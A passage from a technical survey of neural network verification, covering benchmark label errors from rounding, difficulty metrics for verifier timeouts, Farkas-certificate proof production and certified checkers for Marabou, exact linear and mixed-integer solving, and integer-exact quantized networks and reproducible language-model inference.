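The same check would show whether the label or the verifier is wrong in the apparently false reports of violations at 0.999. The label is wrong if the verifier's counterexample lies within ε and has a margin of zero or less in exact arithmetic; otherwise, the verifier is wrong. Troxell and colleagues don't describe doing this check, but their explanation is still the more likely one at 0.999, where the slack is ten times larger than at 0.9999.

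Labels for the 22 polynomial networks, whose neurons raise their input to a power, are correct if the margin is never zero within the input set. To check this, the researchers minimised the square of the margin from 50 random starting points and discarded an instance if the result fell below 10⁻⁶, but this search could miss a zero. Labels for the polynomial and exact-radius instances, 53 of the 225 in total, therefore depend on a numerical calculation that could fail in this way.

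The MEAP proof is sound for the network as designed, but saving a network to a file rounds its weights. Each pair stores the biases γ − w·x₀ and γ + w·x₀. If w·x₀ = 1,000 and γ = 10⁻⁵, the smallest γ in the experiments, single precision rounds these to −1,000 and 1,000, so the margin at x₀ becomes zero and the label is false. Nothing in the paper indicates that any instance has values this large. One can check the stored network by adding each pair's two biases exactly, since the proof holds whenever the sum is positive. The paired-bias networks don't have this problem because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the larger bias can't become the smaller one.

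### The Difficulty Profile

With known answers, we can identify wrong verdicts but not explain timeouts. To explain timeouts, Troxell and colleagues compute five numbers for each instance, which they call its Difficulty Profile. They draw sample inputs xᵢ from the input set and write g for the gradient of the margin at a sample, which lists how fast the margin changes with each input coordinate. L is the lower bound on the margin from interval arithmetic, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

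- Smallest sampled margin: M = min μ(xᵢ).
- Relative gap: G = (M − L) / (|M| + η).
- Unstable fraction: U = unstable neurons / all nonlinear neurons.
- Local complexity: A = log(number of distinct gradients among the samples).
- Effective dimension: D = average of (Σ|gⱼ|)² / (Σgⱼ² + η).

A large G means that interval arithmetic loses much more than the margin it needs to establish. The neuron ranges used for U also come from interval arithmetic. With activation functions other than the ReLU, a neuron counts as unstable if its slope varies by more than a set threshold. To compute A, one divides each gradient by the largest gradient size in the input set and rounds the result to a grid, so nearly equal gradients count as one. D measures how many inputs affect the margin at once. With four inputs, it is 1 if only one matters and 4 if all matter equally.

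On the small network with γ = 0.1, M is 0.1 and L is −0.9, so G is 10. No neuron is unstable and the margin is constant, so U, A and D are all 0.

The two groups of difficult instances mentioned at the start come from two older problem sets, MNIST_fc and oval21. MNIST_fc has 90 instances on fully connected networks, and the five verifiers solved between 35 and 47 of them within 360 seconds. The group with loose bounds is the last 16 instances, whose G is far above the rest. Oval21 has 30 instances on convolutional networks, and the verifiers solved between 3 and 20 of them. The group with too many sensitive inputs is instances 10 to 16, whose D is above 1,000. No more than two of the five verifiers could prove any of them.

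Both explanations are plausible, but others also fit the numbers. G can be huge because the margin is tiny, even if the bound is no looser than usual. On the small network the gap M − L is always 1, so G is about 1/γ. Reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.000005 raises G from 10 to 200,000 without changing any neuron's bounds. Looking at M separately would show whether a tiny margin or a loose bound is responsible. The distinction matters here because rounding and tolerances also cause trouble when the margin is tiny.

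D partly measures input size, because it can never exceed the number of inputs. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so no MNIST_fc instance could have reached 1,000, however hard it was. The hardware may also have contributed to the timeouts, because all the experiments ran on a CPU and α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs. On oval21, α,β-CROWN solved 15 instances and Marabou solved 20.

### Correlation and intervention

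To test the profile more generally, Troxell and colleagues measured how well each number in it separates timeouts from solved instances. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen timeout has a higher value than a randomly chosen solved instance, so 0.5 means no relationship. They also found that the numbers interact. For example, the unstable fraction makes little difference when few inputs affect the margin.

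These are correlations, and they probably look stronger than they are because of how the researchers chose the five numbers. The researchers list 22 other candidates they discarded, typically because those predicted running times or timeouts less well. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of instances for testing the final choice.

The generators offer better evidence because they can change one feature of an instance without changing the correct answer. One experiment did this for α,β-CROWN on the polynomial networks, with five instances per setting. Increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 300 or the number of neurons from 50 to 500 caused no timeouts. Raising the polynomial's degree did cause timeouts. α,β-CROWN solved all five instances at degree 16, three at degree 20 and two at degree 22. Moving the input set closer to the decision boundary had a similar effect. α,β-CROWN solved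 all five instances at a distance of 0.005 but only one at 0.0001.

In every setting, the instances that α,β-CROWN solved took between 6 and 10 seconds on average, while the others reached the 300-second limit. If harder settings had only made the searches larger, more instances would probably have finished between those times. It seems more likely that the bound either suffices almost at once or improves little when the verifier splits, but confirming this would require a log of the bounds.

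A similar experiment could test whether loose bounds explain a timeout. In a paired-bias network, adding a constant to the correct class's score raises the true margin and every bound on it by that constant, without changing the unstable neurons, the gradients or the gap M − L. If a modest increase turns a timeout into a proof, the verifier's bounds were only slightly too low. Troxell and colleagues used constants between 0.001 and 1, but the published results don't isolate their effect.

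None of the five numbers measures rounding error, so they can lead to the wrong diagnosis. On the small network with γ = 10⁻⁷, G is ten million, which seems to indicate extremely loose bounds. Yet a linear relaxation is exact there, and a mixed-integer solver fails because its tolerance is larger than the margin. Rounding can also corrupt the profile. With γ = 2⁻³⁰, the single-precision program from the earlier section returns a negative margin at some inputs, so M may be negative. By the researchers' definition, a negative M means that sampling has found a counterexample, but here the property is true for the real-number network.

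The input-corner instances have the same problem on a larger scale. A rival class's score is a sum of ReLUs minus a constant just large enough to keep it below the correct class's score at every corner of the input set. Such a sum is always largest at a corner, so the property holds throughout the set. The researchers varied the slopes of the ReLUs from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁶. Verifiers slowed down or timed out as G grew, while A and D stayed near zero. The researchers conclude that these instances isolate the effect of loose bounds.

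But steeper slopes also produce larger numbers inside the network, and rounding errors grow with them. PyRAT proved 19 of the 22 instances, as did α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, so PyRAT's more careful rounding made no visible difference to the totals. This is only weak evidence against rounding as the cause, because outward rounding prevents false proofs but doesn't make the bounds more precise. Rerunning the three unsolved instances in higher precision, with the same relaxation and splits, would test directly whether rounding is the cause.

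## Exact solvers and checkable proofs

Test problems with known answers can expose a faulty verifier, but they can't confirm its verdict on a new instance. Exact arithmetic can help with that in two ways. A verifier can compute with fractions throughout, so that it never rounds a bound. Or it can search in ordinary floating point and output a certificate, data that a separate program can check exactly.

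An exact verifier and a floating-point verifier whose proofs are checked can both give "proved" verdicts that are sound for the real-number network. But because of rounding, the floating-point verifier may not find a proof that the exact one would, and then there is no certificate to check. Most work on networks still takes the second approach because exact search is slow. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which SMT solvers, which typically don't round, were highly ineffective at verifying whole networks.

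### A certificate for the small network

A counterexample is its own certificate, since anyone can run the network on it. A "proved" verdict needs something else. Write p for σ(x + 1) and q for σ(x), as before. Both neurons are always active, so the small network amounts to two equations, p − x = 1 and q − x = 0. A violation would mean γ + p − q − 1 ≤ 0, or

p − q ≤ 1 − γ.

Multiply the first equation by −1, the second by 1 and the inequality by 1, then add all three. The variables cancel on the left, and the right side is −1 + 0 + 1 − γ, which leaves

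0 ≤ −γ.

This is false for every positive γ, so no input can satisfy all three conditions, and the property holds. The multipliers −1, 1 and 1 are a Farkas certificate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear equations and inequalities has no solution. Only an equation's multiplier can be negative, because a negative multiplier would reverse an inequality. Finding the multipliers requires solving a linear program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

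The checker still has to do that arithmetic accurately. With γ = 2⁻³⁰, the exact sum is 0 ≤ −2⁻³⁰, which is a contradiction, so the proof is valid. Single precision rounds 1 − γ to 1, so the sum becomes 0 ≤ 0 and the contradiction disappears.

The multipliers can be inaccurate too, since they come from a solver that rounds. If the first one is −(1 + 10⁻⁹), the variables no longer cancel, and a checker that requires exact cancellation would reject the certificate. The verifier Marabou uses a version of the lemma that also accounts for each variable's range, as the safe bounds described earlier do. In this version, multipliers with the error above still prove the property if γ is greater than 10⁻⁹. They fail at γ = 2⁻³⁰, about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the property still holds.

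### Joining certificates across case splits

If a verifier has to split an instance, it needs a certificate for every part. In the modified small network, 3/2 + r − s replaces σ(x + 1), where r = σ(x − 1/2) and s = σ(1/2 − x). Because q equals x, a violation now means

r − s − x ≤ −1/2 − γ.

Splitting at x = 1/2 fixes the sign of each ReLU's input. The same three multipliers, −1 and 1 for the two equations and 1 for the violation, then give a contradiction on each half.

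| Part of the input set | First equation | Second equation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 1/2 | r − x = −1/2 | s = 0 | 0 ≤ −γ |
| x ≤ 1/2 | r = 0 | s + x = 1/2 | 0 ≤ −γ |

The result is a proof tree with one split and two leaves. To accept it, a checker must confirm that the two parts cover the whole input set and that both leaves lead to a contradiction.

It must also confirm the equations. The equation s = 0 holds because 1/2 − x is never positive on that half, and a ReLU returns 0 when its input isn't positive. Adding up linear constraints doesn't prove it. Marabou records many ReLU steps of this kind as lemmas. Each lemma contains a Farkas certificate for its starting bound and identifies the ReLU rule it applies, and the checker accepts only rules on a fixed list.

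### Proofs from Marabou

Isac and colleagues added this kind of proof to Marabou. This was difficult partly because a single linear program can involve thousands of bound tightenings, many of which turn out not to matter. Marabou keeps two vectors of multipliers for each variable instead of storing a justification for every tightening. One vector gives the variable's current lower bound directly as a combination of the original constraints, and the other gives its upper bound. Marabou updates them whenever a bound changes.

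The evaluation used 180 instances from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou reported 113 of the properties as proved, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of those leaves, in 16 instances. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to running time on average, and checking them took less time than the original search.

The full overhead may be higher than 5.7%, because the researchers had to switch off the bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes a later version, still lists proof production as compatible with only some of the tool's features. The 2022 version also simplified each instance before it began recording the proof, so the proof didn't cover that step. The checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect its decisions too.

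Besides their use in checking, the certificates let *PICID* (2025) learn from subproblems that Marabou has already settled, so that the search can rule out other combinations of neuron signs.

### A checker with its own correctness proof

In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. The new checker computes with exact fractions. On five ACAS Xu proofs, a full check took between 5 and 37 minutes, 121 to 180 times as long as with the C++ version.

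Exact arithmetic accounts for only part of that slowdown. Storing the vectors in a different data structure, with the same arithmetic, made full checks slower still, by a factor of 1.1 on one proof and 39 on another.

The 2023 checker was exact but not yet proved correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues supply most of that proof in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025). Their theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree, the constraints at its root have no solution. The argument starts at the leaves, where Farkas' lemma rules out a solution, and works up. At each split, any solution of the parent would also have to satisfy one of the two children, and neither child has a solution. If the checker rejects a proof, it can identify the part that failed.

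They tested it on 276 instances from a vehicle-collision network with 137 ReLUs and 180 instances from a robot controller with 32 ReLUs. All proofs were smaller than 5 megabytes. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Network | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot controller | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Even on these small networks, the verified checker takes almost five times as long to check a proof as Marabou took to find it. Both checkers accepted every proof, so exact arithmetic caught no errors that floating point missed in this experiment.

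The theorem doesn't cover the lemmas about ReLUs. The checker has code for these lemmas, but nobody has proved that code correct, and the researchers switched the lemmas off in Marabou for this test. Marabou needs them for larger networks, and Desmartin and colleagues found in 2023 that they make up most of a typical proof.

A second gap is that the checker takes the constraints at the root as given. They include a range for every neuron, which Marabou computes by propagating bounds through the network. If rounding makes a range slightly too narrow, the constraints leave out some of the network's behaviour. The checker could then accept a proof that is valid for those constraints but doesn't establish the property for the network. Users also have to trust Imandra itself and the software that translates the network and property into constraints.

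*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes certificates that could close the gap in the neuron ranges. These certificates can show that one inequality follows from others, as well as that a system has no solution. In the small network, for example, adding p − x = 1 and x ≤ 1 gives p ≤ 2, so the multipliers 1 and 1 certify the upper end of p's range. All the multipliers are fractions, and the variables must cancel exactly. The solver can use floating point to find the multipliers, as long as it converts its answer to correct fractions at the end.

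Gokavarapu proves that every linear inequality that follows from a solvable system of linear constraints has a certificate of this kind. He also proves that an unsolvable system in d variables has a certificate that uses at most d + 1 of its constraints, however many there are. But d includes the variables for internal neurons, and the limit applies to each leaf separately, so a proof can still be very large. The paper has no implementation or timings, so it is unknown how much computation the certificates require in practice.

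### The size of proofs

A proof has at least one certificate for every leaf of the search tree. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the proof grows with it. There is probably no general way to avoid this. Isac and colleagues (2022) point out that a method for producing short proofs of every true property would show that NP equals coNP. Whether the two are equal is an open question, but most computer scientists expect that they are not.

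Many proofs are much longer than they need to be because Marabou records lemmas that it never uses. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) find these lemmas by searching backwards from a leaf. They identify the bounds that the leaf's contradiction depends on, then the lemmas that produced those bounds, and continue back to the original constraints. They then remove any lemma that the search didn't reach.

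When a contradiction is stronger than necessary, the second step removes the lemmas that contribute least to it and stops before the contradiction is lost. In one example, the constraints at a leaf add up to a quantity that must equal 0 but can't exceed −2. Without one of the lemmas, the upper limit rises to −1, which is still a contradiction, so that lemma is unnecessary.

The table shows averages for six sets of problems, before and after both steps. Size is the number of certificates, counting leaves and lemmas, and times are in seconds.

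| Problem set | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after | Search before | Search after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 266 | 295 |
| Control certificates | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 | 87 | 93 |
| MNIST classifier | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 | 1,278 | 1,583 |
| Maxpool and leaky ReLU | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 61 | 60 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
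| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

On the MNIST classifier, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it, so proofs aren't always quick to check. That classifier has seven layers of 250 neurons, which is small by current standards.

Recording a proof can also make a search fail. Marabou's original proof-recording version, given 16 gigabytes of memory, ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu instances. With only the first step of the minimization, Marabou settled 28 more instances and never ran out of memory, although it reached the five-hour limit on 29. Unused lemmas had been filling the memory, but someone who saw only the 57 crashes might have blamed all of them on the number of cases.

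Minimization has a drawback when the checker rounds. It uses up slack in a contradiction, which can move the result closer to zero, where a small rounding error matters more. The published pseudocode allows the slack to reach exactly zero, which is no longer a contradiction at a leaf, though the program may handle that case differently. An exact checker would reject such a leaf but would accept one whose result is only slightly below zero.

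### Solving linear and mixed-integer problems exactly

The inaccurate multiplier −(1 + 10⁻⁹) is very close to the correct value, −1. Exact linear solvers exploit this kind of closeness by using floating point to get near the answer, then exact arithmetic to finish.

One technique, iterative refinement, repeatedly solves for the remaining error. Suppose a calculator that keeps three digits solves 3x = 1 and gets x = 0.333. The exact error is 1 − 3 · 0.333 = 0.001. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives a new problem, 3d = 1, which the calculator again solves as d = 0.333. Adding d/1,000 to the first answer gives 0.333333. Each round adds three correct digits, although the calculator still keeps only three digits in its own calculations.

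For a linear program, the solver computes how far its solution violates each constraint, magnifies those violations and solves for a correction. The magnification lets the solver detect violations that were within its tolerance. For instance, the false counterexample on the small network with γ = 10⁻⁷ violates its constraint by 10⁻⁷. Multiplying that violation by a million gives 0.1, which exceeds the tolerance.

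Rational reconstruction then turns the decimal into a fraction. Two different fractions whose denominators are at most D are at least 1/D² apart, so at most one of them lies within 1/(2D²) of any given number. The approximation 0.333333 is close enough to 1/3 to exclude every other fraction with a denominator up to about 1,200. The solver finds 1/3 and confirms it by checking that 3 · 1/3 = 1. If the check fails, the solver computes more digits.

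An exact solver can also start from the constraints that hold with equality at the optimum. An ordinary solver often identifies these correctly even when its numbers are slightly off, and solving them as equations with fractions then gives the exact optimum. If the constraints were wrong and the result fails an exact check, the solver tries again with higher precision.

Throughout its search, an exact mixed-integer solver discards a subproblem only if a valid bound or a proof of infeasibility justifies it, and accepts a solution only if every constraint holds exactly. In the ReLU encoding, the variable a must then be exactly 0 or 1, so an inactive neuron can no longer have a positive output.

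Solving every linear program exactly is usually unnecessary, because the safe bounds described earlier often suffice and take much less time to compute. Cook and colleagues therefore extended SCIP into a hybrid solver that uses those bounds where possible and exact linear programming when they aren't enough.

SCIP has included an exact mode since version 10. It can record its proof as a VIPR certificate, a list of inequalities that each follow from earlier ones. Some steps add up inequalities with multipliers, as in a Farkas certificate. Others rely on a variable being a whole number, so that a ≤ 0.7 implies a ≤ 0. Another rule combines the two branches of a split by keeping an inequality that holds in both. A separate program can check the list line by line.

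Cook and colleagues timed their solver on general optimization problems, so the slowdown on neural networks could be quite different. Wide neuron ranges in deep networks weaken the safe bounds, so the solver would have to do more of its computation in exact arithmetic.

### What a rejected certificate shows

When a checker rejects a certificate, at least one step of the proof has failed, but the property may still be true. In the 2022 Marabou experiment, 77 leaves failed the check, about one in 19,000. Isac and colleagues used cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, to confirm in less than 20 seconds per leaf that none contained a counterexample, so Marabou's conclusion was correct at every rejected leaf. If the SMT solver also produces a proof, that proof can replace the rejected certificate in the tree.

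This suggests a practical compromise: use a fast verifier for most of the search and a slower, exact solver for the few steps that fail. This worked on ACAS Xu because the failed leaves were much easier to solve than the original instances.

The experiment didn't establish why the 77 certificates failed. Most affected instances had only a few bad leaves, but one had many. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical trouble, perhaps from very small coefficients in the equations. In the 2025 experiments, certification failed again, this time on a single ACAS Xu instance, and they could only suggest that Marabou was numerically unstable on it. The multipliers may have been inaccurate, but the C++ checker could also have rejected correct ones because of its own rounding. Running an exact checker on the same multipliers would distinguish these possibilities.

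Rounding and a bug can make a proof step fail in the same way. On the small network with γ = 2⁻³⁰, a single-precision checker gets 0 ≤ 0 because 1 − γ rounds to 1. A program that left γ out of the constraint would also get 0 ≤ 0. To tell the two causes apart, one has to rebuild the constraint from the network and the property, then repeat the sum exactly with the same multipliers. If the result is 0 ≤ −2⁻³⁰, the multipliers were right and the error is in the stored constraint or the checker's arithmetic. Comparing the stored constraint with the rebuilt one and repeating the conversion in higher precision show whether γ was rounded away or never included.

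A large failure makes a bug more likely. With the multiplier −(1 + 10⁻⁹), the proof at γ = 2⁻³⁰ falls short by about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. If a bug changed the sign of the first multiplier instead, the proof would fall short by almost 2. However, badly scaled equations can also magnify rounding errors, and a bug can cause a small failure, as the missing γ shows.

### Where exact methods run into trouble

Exact numbers can become very long. Adding 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7 gives 71/105, and in a long calculation the numerators and denominators can keep growing. Running a network exactly is manageable because floating-point weights are fractions whose denominators are powers of two. Multiplying two 24-bit numbers gives a 48-bit number, so each layer adds about 24 bits. After 50 layers, the numbers have roughly 1,200 bits, plus some more for the sums and differences in scale.

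Solving equations is much worse because it involves division. The solution to n equations with whole-number coefficients is a ratio of two determinants. If the coefficients have up to B bits, each determinant can have up to about

n·(B + ½·log₂ n)

bits. For 1,000 equations with 24-bit coefficients, that is about 29,000 bits, or nearly 9,000 decimal digits for a single number. Most systems stay well below this limit, especially if each equation involves only a few variables.

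This is one reason checking exactly tends to take less computation than solving exactly. Checking a Farkas certificate involves no division, and if the multipliers are double-precision numbers, the checker's numbers stay fairly short. Marabou's version of the lemma can often work despite small errors in these multipliers. Gokavarapu's version requires exact cancellation, so its multipliers may need to be long fractions. His method removes their common factors, and his d + 1 limit restricts how many multipliers there are, but neither limits how many digits each one has.

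Some functions don't have exact fractional values. Softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, uses the exponential function, and eˣ is irrational for every nonzero fraction x. This doesn't matter at the end of a classifier, since the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. But language models and vision transformers also use softmax in their attention layers, where a verifier has to enclose each value between two fractions and the proof has to justify those bounds too. Desmartin and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that Marabou doesn't produce proofs for such approximations, so its certificates cover only functions made of straight pieces, such as the ReLU.

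An unfinished search has no complete certificate either. When a verifier times out, the leaves it has closed may each have a valid certificate, but together they prove the property for only part of the input set. If the modified small network's verifier stopped after the first leaf, for instance, it would have proved the property for x ≥ 1/2 and left the remaining inputs undecided. Checking the closed leaves exactly wouldn't show how close the verifier was to a complete proof.

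## Networks that compute in exact arithmetic

An exact verifier can determine what a network does in real-number arithmetic, but the running network rounds. Computing in integers removes this mismatch, because the verifier can analyse the same calculation the chip performs. Many deployed networks already use small integers because they take less memory and energy than floating-point numbers.

### Where the rounding goes

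A quantized network stores each weight and each neuron's value as an integer with few bits, often 8, and a fixed scale. If F binary digits come after the point, the integer n stands for n/2^F. With F = 8, the small network's input becomes an integer X from 0 to 256, the constant 1 becomes 256, and γ = 0.1 becomes 26, the nearest integer to 25.6. The margin is then

(X + 256) − X − 256 + 26 = 26

for every X. No step rounds, so any processor with wide enough registers returns 26 in any order of addition, and running the network on all 257 inputs proves the property.

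The only rounding occurred during the conversion, which changed γ from 0.1 to about 0.1016. That change is harmless, but the same conversion rounds γ = 2⁻³⁰ to 0, which makes the integer network's margin exactly 0 at every input. A verdict of "violated" is then correct for the integer network, although the property holds for the original one.

Most networks also round between layers. The product of two numbers with F digits after the point has 2F of them, so the network has to drop some before it passes the result on. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, define a neuron with integer inputs xⱼ, weights wⱼ and bias b by three steps:

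s = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b, r = ⌊s / 2ᵏ⌋, y = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, r)).

The first step is exact, the second rounds down, and the third is a ReLU with an upper limit. If k = 8 and s = 384, the quotient is 1.5 and the neuron passes on 1. A chip that rounded halves up would pass on 2. Neither value is an error, but the two chips run different networks, so a proof for one does not necessarily hold for the other. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) therefore includes the rules for rounding and for numbers that are too large in its definition of the arithmetic.

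Binarized networks use the least precision, with a single bit per neuron. If the two values stand for +1 and −1, and the weights are also +1 or −1, a neuron's output depends only on whether enough of its inputs match its weights. The whole network can then be written as a logical formula, which a solver can handle without arithmetic on fractions.

### Overflow and the order of addition

Integer addition is associative, so the order of a sum doesn't matter as long as every partial sum fits in the register. Otherwise, the result depends on how the processor handles overflow. A signed 8-bit register holds numbers from −128 to 127. A sum that passes 127 continues from −128 with wrapping, and stays at 127 with saturation. The table shows both for the numbers 100, 100 and −100.

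| Order | Wrapping | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| (100 + 100) − 100 | −56 − 100, which wraps to 100 | 127 − 100 = 27 |
| (100 − 100) + 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

Wrapping is addition modulo 256, which is still associative, so the two overflows in the first row cancel. Saturation discards the 73 units above 127, and no later step can recover them.

Wrapping gives the right answer if the final sum fits, even when some partial sums don't. If the final sum doesn't fit, wrapping gives the same wrong answer in every order. For example, 100 + 100 + 100 comes to 44 in 8-bit arithmetic. The verifier has to wrap in the same way, or it will compute 300 and prove properties of a different network.

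The upper limit in the quantized neuron is also a form of saturation, but it doesn't make the result depend on the order of addition because the neuron applies it only once, after finishing the sum.

Designers usually prevent overflow by adding in a wider register. A sum of n products of B-bit numbers needs about 2B + log₂ n bits (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019, *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*). With 8-bit numbers and 1,024 inputs, that is 26 bits, which fits in a 32-bit register. But on certain older processors, the oneDNN library adds pairs of 8-bit products in an intermediate 16-bit register that saturates (Chen, 2026, *The Integer Alibi*).

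### Integer sums with floating-point scaling

Many "8-bit" language models use integer arithmetic only for the sums. Chen ran one such model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a single graphics processor with two interchangeable routines for 8-bit matrix multiplication, CUTLASS and Triton. Each routine reproduced its own output exactly after a restart, but the two produced different text for all 64 prompts in the largest test.

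Chen had checked that the integer sums were too small to overflow, so they couldn't be the cause. But after computing each sum, both routines multiply it by two floating-point scales, one for the inputs and one for the weights, and round the result to BF16. Computing (sum · s₁) · s₂ can round differently from sum · (s₁ · s₂).

To test this explanation, Chen gave both routines identical inputs from all 196 matrix multiplications in the model, and from 252 in a larger one. Their outputs never differed by more than the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers. Chen then rounded the weight scales to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it causes no rounding unless the result is extremely large or small. With these scales, every layer's outputs matched exactly, and so did the generated text in runs with 8 and 16 prompts. This evidence is stronger than that for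 most diagnoses of numerical trouble, because a proof rules out one stage and changing another removes the difference. Chen does not present the altered scales as ready for deployment.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that even floating-point inference is identical from run to run if the processor model, software, number format and division of work stay fixed. Integer arithmetic also makes results agree between different kinds of hardware, provided that no floating-point step remains.

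### Language models computed entirely in integers

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes a program called tritify that removes those remaining steps. It replaces functions such as the exponential with integer lookup tables and computes square roots in integers. Its weights have about 19 bits, far more than in a typical quantized network, which keeps the conversion error small.

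Karim compared the outputs' SHA-256 hashes, which in practice differ if the outputs differ by even one bit. The hashes matched in every comparison in the table.

| Model | What Karim compared |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | An Apple processor and an AMD server processor, on 512 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| SAM 2.1, which outlines objects in images | Slow and fast versions of the code, with one or many threads |
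| OLMoE-1B-7B | One machine and six sharing the work, including two Raspberry Pis |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 107 billion parameters | One machine and three sharing the work, for a seven-token answer |

There is less evidence for graphics processors, only one matrix multiplication that gave the same result on an Apple graphics chip as on a central processor.

Karim doesn't claim that tritify is faster than floating point. Processing 512 tokens with the half-billion-parameter Qwen model took 11.4 seconds with all optimizations and 133.7 seconds without them. The three machines running GLM-4.5-Air took more than ten minutes to answer that the capital of France is Paris.

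The integer models don't exactly match the floating-point ones. On the 512-token test, the two versions of Qwen chose the same next token at 509 positions. At the other three, the leading candidates were almost tied. If no score differs by more than ε between the versions, only a lead of more than 2ε guarantees the same choice. A property proved for one version could therefore fail for the other.

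Matching outputs across machines are weak evidence that an implementation is correct. An early version of tritify set a small constant in OLMoE to 10⁻⁶, while the original model uses 10⁻⁵. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and this version agreed with the original on only 45.5% of those choices. After the correction, agreement rose to 508 out of 512 (99.2%). The six-machine run used the faulty version, yet its output matched the single machine's bit for bit because every machine used the same wrong constant.

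Tritify's scores can also depend on whether it processes a prompt all at once or token by token, because it sets the scale for a whole block of values from the largest one. In Karim's test, the scores changed but the chosen tokens did not, and the floating-point version's scores stayed the same. A verifier would have to treat everything in the block as part of the input. According to Karim, another project, Barry's detllm, doesn't have this dependence and gives identical output for a small Qwen model on two generations of NVIDIA graphics processors and on AMD, Intel and Apple central processors.

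Karim made all these measurements, and the paper reports no outside check. Karim's company, Pelloran, sells a system built on tritify. According to the paper, the code, full hashes and exact commands will be available only on release. Others can then easily test the claims by running the same model and comparing hashes.

### Floating-point networks that never round

A network can compute exactly without integer hardware. Single precision represents every whole number up to 2²⁴, so it works like integer arithmetic as long as the numbers stay within that range. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) bases a method of proof on this.

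Suppose every term a neuron adds, including its bias, is a multiple of 2⁻ᵉ, and let M be the sum of the terms' absolute values in units of 2⁻ᵉ. If M is at most 2²⁴, every partial sum is a whole number of units with magnitude at most 2²⁴, whatever the order of addition. Single precision represents all these numbers exactly, so no rounding occurs. If this holds for every neuron on every input in a set, the network running in single precision gives the same outputs as it would in exact arithmetic. If the set is also finite, running the network on each input and confirming that the property holds proves it for both versions.

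If γ = 2⁻²⁰ in the small network and x takes only multiples of 2⁻²⁰, the largest terms are 2, 1, 1 and γ. They add up to 2²² + 1 units of 2⁻²⁰, so the theorem applies. With 2⁻²² in place of 2⁻²⁰, the total is 2²⁴ + 1 of the smaller units, which is one over the limit. The sums might still be exact, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. With γ = 2⁻³⁰, the total is far above the limit, which is consistent with the negative margins that the single-precision program returned earlier.

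The theorem requires standard rounding in single precision or better, and a program that doesn't replace extremely small numbers with zero. Sixteen-bit formats, NVIDIA's reduced-precision TF32 mode, and fast convolution methods that compute different intermediate values, such as Winograd's, break these conditions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the theorem to networks whose weights a language model had written from a plain-language specification, without any training. One network reproduces an 8-bit arithmetic-logic unit, the part of a processor that adds numbers and compares bits. It has 8,840 weights, and its largest M is 1,279. It performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, so it has 5 · 256 · 256 = 327,680 possible inputs. Running the network on all of them took 4.5 seconds and proved it correct.

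Because the theorem excludes rounding, a failed check must have some other cause. A network for finding the day of the week got every date from 1600 to 2399 wrong by one day. The language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, and correcting it made the network exact. Random testing can miss errors. When the researchers altered single weights, testing with 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network inexact.

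Checking every input soon becomes impractical, however. At the rate of the arithmetic unit, checking all 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit card numbers would take more than 4,000 years. The researchers proved their card-number network correct in 0.1 seconds by tracking the 145 states it can reach as it adds up the digits. That shortcut depends on the simple structure of a written network. For a classifier of 784-pixel images, letting each pixel stay the same or change by one step up or down gives 3⁷⁸⁴ inputs, about 10³⁷⁴.

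Trained networks would also rarely meet the condition on M. A single-precision weight near 0.1 can be an odd multiple of 2⁻²⁷. Two such weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, add up to about 27 million units of 2⁻²⁷, which exceeds the limit of 16.8 million. Quantizing the weights and inputs to 8 bits reduces the largest product to 127 · 127 = 16,129 units, so a neuron with up to 1,040 inputs and no bias stays within the limit.

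Some written networks also fail the condition, including one that reads Roman numerals and has weights such as 0.01, which has no exact binary representation. For these, the researchers bounded the rounding error layer by layer, much as Murray does. The Roman numeral network's margin was 57 times the bound. They certified 12 of their 15 networks as exact on a stated set of inputs. They have promised to publish the weights and code, which would let others repeat the checks on an ordinary computer.

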